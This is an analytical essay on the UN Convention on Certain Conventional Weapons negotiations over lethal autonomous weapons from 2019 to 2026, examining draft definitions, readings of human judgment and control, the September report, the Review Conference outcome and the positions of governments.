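In November 2019, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed eleven guiding principles, two of which directly concern oversight. One is that "human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained", because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. The other is that interaction between humans and machines should ensure compliance with international law, though it "may take various forms" and can happen at various stages of a weapon's life. The quality and extent of that interaction should depend on the operational context and on what the weapon can do.

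These principles are political commitments that create no new legal duties, and they leave every major academic position open. A government that insists on target approval can cite the need for human responsibility, and one that relies on testing and a careful launch can cite the reference to various stages. In that respect, the second principle resembles Merel Ekelhof's account of control spread across a military organisation, but it omits Ekelhof's requirement to identify who makes each critical decision.

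Retaining responsibility is also a weaker requirement than retaining control. An army could make an officer answerable for everything a munition does but give that officer no means of stopping it. This would satisfy the wording about responsibility while creating the kind of human "crumple zone" that Elish describes.

### From principles to a draft instrument

In 2023 the parties gave the Group the more specific task of formulating, by consensus, the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (mandate reprinted in United Nations, 2025). The elements could so end up in a binding treaty, a political declaration or no instrument at all. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the Group, kept a "rolling text" that he revised after each round of talks.

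Much of the difficulty was in defining autonomous weapons. In a briefing reproduced in Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, the Chair listed disputes over whether to include existing defensive systems, what role a human operator must have, and how to separate lethal from non-lethal weapons. Sari reports that by 5 June 2026 the draft covered any weapon that, together with its supporting technology, can "identify, select, and engage a target" without its operator intervening.

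A November 2024 version covered weapons that "identify and/or select, and engage" targets. The later wording uses only "and", so a weapon must be able to perform all three functions, and fewer weapons qualify. Sari doubts that such connecting words can achieve what governments intend, because humans nearly always contribute to identification and selection by setting the target profile. He would instead define the weapon by how the operator and the machine divide the work.

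The draft required human judgment and control but did not insist that either be constant or direct. A year earlier, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the Chair had asked whether humans could sometimes exercise judgment and control indirectly, "for instance before the system autonomously selects and engages a target". If so, the decision to activate the weapon can be enough in some circumstances, provided that the person who makes it knows enough about the weapon and the surroundings.

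### Two readings of "by a human"

The June draft also called for an assessment of legal obligations "by a human". Lawyers can read those three words strictly or loosely.

On the strict reading, a person must make every legal assessment in an attack, including whether the particular object being targeted is a military objective and whether the harm around it would be excessive. Software could supply facts, such as the number of people nearby, but could not draw the legal conclusion. If Sari is right that verification cannot be complete until the weapon has found its target, this reading would require a person to examine nearly every target after launch, which Lieblich and Benvenisti would welcome.

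On the loose reading, a person must judge whether it would be lawful to use this weapon against this type of target, in this place and for this long. The weapon then applies that judgment to the objects it encounters. A crew that studied the valley, excluded the village and set a two-hour limit would have assessed its legal obligations, even though nobody looked at the lorry. If the crew must consider every strike the weapon could carry out, this reading is close to the ICRC's view of activation. Otherwise, it is closer to McFarland's argument that people exercise control through the instructions they give.

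The loose reading fits the rest of the draft better. The draft allows indirect control, which is hard to reconcile with requiring a new human assessment of every target. The strict reading would also make the rule apply to very few weapons. If a person must decide whether each target is lawful before the weapon can strike it, that person will usually have determined the target, and the draft's definition excludes weapons whose targets a person has determined.

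The strict reading would make the rule work as a ban, because no weapon could both meet the definition and comply. Defenders of that reading could argue that this is the rule's purpose, but governments that oppose any ban on these weapons are unlikely to have accepted what would have been the text's most important provision in a three-word phrase. Supporters of a ban would do better to state it explicitly.

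### How nominal approval could take a weapon outside the rules

The exclusion follows the definition. A weapon is not a lethal autonomous weapon system when the people who plan, decide upon or carry out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets" it will engage. Sari traces this sentence to 5 March 2026, when it used the verb "chooses", which had been changed to "determines" by June.

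The exclusion makes sense for a guided missile that an officer fires at a known bunker. Without it, a treaty on autonomous weapons might also regulate many missiles already in service.

The definition works less well when software proposes the target. Suppose an army buys drones that search for troop carriers, and each drone sends its operator pictures to approve. The operator has five seconds for each picture and approves almost every one. If that approval counts as determining the target, the drone falls outside the definition, and none of the text's rules on human judgment, testing and predictability for autonomous weapons apply to it. A second army uses the same drones without the approval step, but a trained supervisor watches one drone at a time and has two minutes to stop it. Those drones fall within the definition and have to meet all the rules, although civilians near them are probably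 safer.

An army could then gain an advantage under the rules just by adding an approval button. This danger is realistic because people readily accept a machine's recommendations under time pressure. The same danger led Sharkey to reject level 3, even though it requires human approval.

One reply is that existing law still covers a weapon outside the definition. The operator must do everything feasible to verify the target, and allowing only five seconds may breach that duty if the army could have allowed a minute. This is true, but relying on it gives up the extra protection that made a new text worth negotiating. The other reply is that "determine" requires more than assent, so if an operator accepts whatever the software proposes, the software has made the choice. That interpretation would close most of the gap, but the wording does not require it, and an army that wanted to avoid the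 rules would argue that assent is enough.

A more reliable remedy would be to state what a determination involves. The text could exclude a weapon only if the person had enough information to judge the target, enough time to use that information and a real power to refuse. Governments would then have to debate how much time is enough, which the current exclusion lets them avoid.

According to a United Nations transcript, the Chair recorded on 4 September, shortly before the Group adopted its report, that a "specific group of targets" means one that the personnel have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. A category within which the weapon decides what to strike does not qualify. The Pentagon makes almost the same distinction, which leaves the same doubt about tanks that scatter before the weapon arrives.

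The Chair also recorded that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, not on its intended purpose. The drones with an "approve" button could therefore meet the definition if they can also attack without it, even if an army calls them semi-autonomous. But the exclusion depends on what people did in a particular attack. The Chair asked states to read the exclusion and the definition together, and a lawyer arguing that the button is enough would start with the exclusion.

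### What survived in the September report

On the morning of 4 September it was still uncertain whether there would be a report, and *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) described diplomats' doubts that day. The Group adopted the report by consensus that night, after the Chair stopped the clock to gain time.

A week later, the Chair summarized the result at a meeting to prepare the Review Conference, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report contains a definition and confirms that humanitarian law applies. It requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law, and describes how people exercise them. It also requires that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect, and it covers responsibility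 and accountability. Italy's delegate added that humans may exercise judgment and control "directly or indirectly", so the report keeps the most permissive feature of the June draft.

The central phrase also changed. Earlier drafts called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but in September the American and Turkish delegates both spoke of "control and human judgment". In that order, "human" no longer clearly describes the control. A lawyer could argue that a technical limit, such as software that keeps a drone inside a search area, provides the control while a person provides the judgment. The difference would matter most for a weapon that nobody can contact after launch.

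The GGE on LAWS dropped several stricter provisions during the negotiations. Its December 2025 draft limited targets to those that are military by nature, such as warships and tanks, but its July 2026 draft did not. The ICRC objected to this change in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), and called for both the restriction and a ban on weapons that target people. Even so, the ICRC considered the July draft a strong enough basis for negotiating a treaty. It particularly valued the draft's ban on using weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, and its four detailed measures for putting human judgment and control into practice.

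The ban appears to have stayed in the text, since the Turkish delegate listed that paragraph among those that use the word "must". Some of the practical measures seem to have been dropped. Panama's delegate regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply human judgment and control in practice. France listed other gaps: the legal review of modified weapons, limits on a weapon's ability to change the parameters of its own mission, technical standards for tests, and ways to make accountability work. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

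One deletion shows why consensus tends to weaken such texts. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of 3 September, the Chair explained that he had removed a paragraph because he could find no verb that every government would accept. According to Austria, the paragraph dealt with manufacturing and other matters. Some governments rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but "should" risked turning duties that already bind states into advice.

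Human Rights Watch had asked for much more. In its January *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), it objected that the draft's prohibitions largely repeated existing law. It wanted an explicit ban on weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control, but cared less about whether the text used that term. After the September session, it judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the progress made but was sufficient for negotiations to begin.

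### Does the September report have any legal effect?

The report is not a treaty, as delegates from France and Portugal said while negotiating it. It could still indirectly affect how lawyers interpret existing treaties, because they must take into account later agreements between the parties about what a treaty means. A text that 128 states accept might count as evidence of how those states understand the rules on attacks.

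Türkiye tried to prevent that by putting on record that the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. In Türkiye's view, "must" only repeats duties each state already has, and accepting the word does not concede that those duties are customary law. Its delegate also said the text allows autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human authorized beforehand, which supports the loose reading of "by a human".

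One government's statement makes it harder to claim that all 128 agreed on a legal interpretation, though it does not determine what the others meant. The claim is also harder to make because the rules on planning and deciding upon attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a different treaty with different parties. The report is better evidence that no government openly defends using these weapons without any human judgment than that the law requires a particular form of human judgment.

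In substance, the oversight in the report resembles the distributed control that Ekelhof and DiNapoli describe. It includes a predictability requirement that Schmitt and Thurnher would also accept. It is looser than the ICRC's proposals because it lacks their limits on targets. It reflects little of the position held by Heyns, Asaro and Lieblich, since a weapon could select and kill a person without anyone having considered that person.

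### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Group recommended that the convention's Seventh Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. The second recommendation caused the dispute. A coalition of 50 states, including Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Brazil and Mexico, had called on 22 October for a strict mandate to negotiate. According to the Guardian, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), their plan provided for 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. The Group had previously met for ten days a year.

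The talks ended early on Saturday 21 November. The conference gave the Group two more years and asked it "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument, but did not decide whether that instrument will be binding. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) follows the Guardian in blaming Russia for the outcome, while JURIST attributes it to both American and Russian opposition.

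Journalists disagreed about whether this was a failure. The Guardian reported a collapse, while *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express, described the same decision as opening a path to an agreement. Both descriptions are partly right. The new mandate is for an instrument, while the previous one was only for elements of one, which is a modest advance. But two years of work could still produce a declaration that repeats the September text, and any of the 128 parties can block even that.

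The convention's record gives little reason to expect new rules quickly. Its parties last restricted the use of a weapon in 1996, when they tightened the rules on mines. They adopted a further protocol in 2003, but it dealt with clearing unexploded munitions.

### What the main governments want

States in Geneva disagree more about who decides what role humans should have than about whether they should have one. Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting that human control is an important means of complying with the law, but that each state should choose its forms and methods. The United States praised the agreed paragraphs on control and human judgment and asked for more expert work, including smaller groups on legal and technical questions and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Both positions would leave an army free to decide for itself whether a person must approve targets.

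| Government | New binding rules | Human role |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Opposes them; prefers national measures under existing law | Judgment that varies with the context |
| Russia | Opposes them; sees no convincing case for further limits | Human control in whatever form each state chooses |
| China | Supports developing rules by consensus | Has proposed banning only a narrow class of weapons, including those that nobody can stop |
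| Britain | Did not join the 50-state call; wants a mandate with broad support | Safeguards throughout the weapon's life |
| France | Supports negotiations but would compromise on the mandate | Human control, with some weapons banned and others regulated |
| Austria | Wants a binding protocol as soon as possible | Humans must always remain in control |
| Türkiye | Opposes any binding instrument | No requirement of constant, direct control |

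China has supported new law in principle since 2018, but its proposed ban would cover only weapons that combine several extreme features, such as having no human involvement during the whole task, being impossible to switch off and evolving through learning. Few armies would want such a weapon. A munition with an "abort" command could escape the ban even if its operator had no time to use the command, so the proposal would require less oversight than many scholars who reject a treaty would.

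European governments are also divided. France and Italy joined the call for negotiations, but Britain did not. Switzerland wants a binding instrument but would accept one that combines binding rules with political commitments. Austria, Belgium and Ireland went further and led the push for a treaty within a year, with Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Panama's delegate suggested that the Group meet for no more than five days if it was only going to repeat its discussions.

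Support for action is much wider in the UN General Assembly, though its resolutions on autonomous weapons are not binding. In November 2025 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, adopted a resolution calling on the parties to complete the elements with a view to future negotiations. The vote was 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those voting against. A year earlier, the United States had voted in favour of another resolution on these weapons, which the committee adopted by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions.

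Support shrinks as the commitment becomes more specific. The 2025 resolution won the votes of 156 states, but the Guardian counted more than 100 that wanted new law. Varella (2026) reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that the number of states in the Geneva talks ready to start negotiating from the draft had risen from over 40 to over 70 by March 2026. Fifty states signed the October plan, and seven led the demand for a treaty within a year. These figures do not show how many governments would require target approval, because a state can want a treaty and still accept supervision or a careful activation decision instead.

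Treaty supporters have a fuller idea of control than the September report contains. In a Lieber Institute analysis, Masoud Zamani summarizes what states told the UN Secretary-General in 2024. They said humans should have enough information and should be able to limit targets, time, area and scale, to change the weapon's mission, and to interrupt or deactivate it. Zamani objects that this list mixes legal duties with technical features and does not account for the differences between weapons. A munition that cannot return or receive orders fails the last two requirements, however carefully its crew chose the place and time. Zamani thinks meaningful human control works better as a framework for reviewing and designing weapons than as a test for soldiers in battle.

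The supporters could also negotiate outside the convention, where Russia and the United States would have no veto. States did this with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but warned in September against moving the talks elsewhere, and India and South Korea also oppose parallel rules. A separate treaty could require target approval for attacks on people and define approval strictly enough to exclude a five-second glance. It would bind only the states that joined, and the governments now investing most in these weapons would probably stay out, at least at first.
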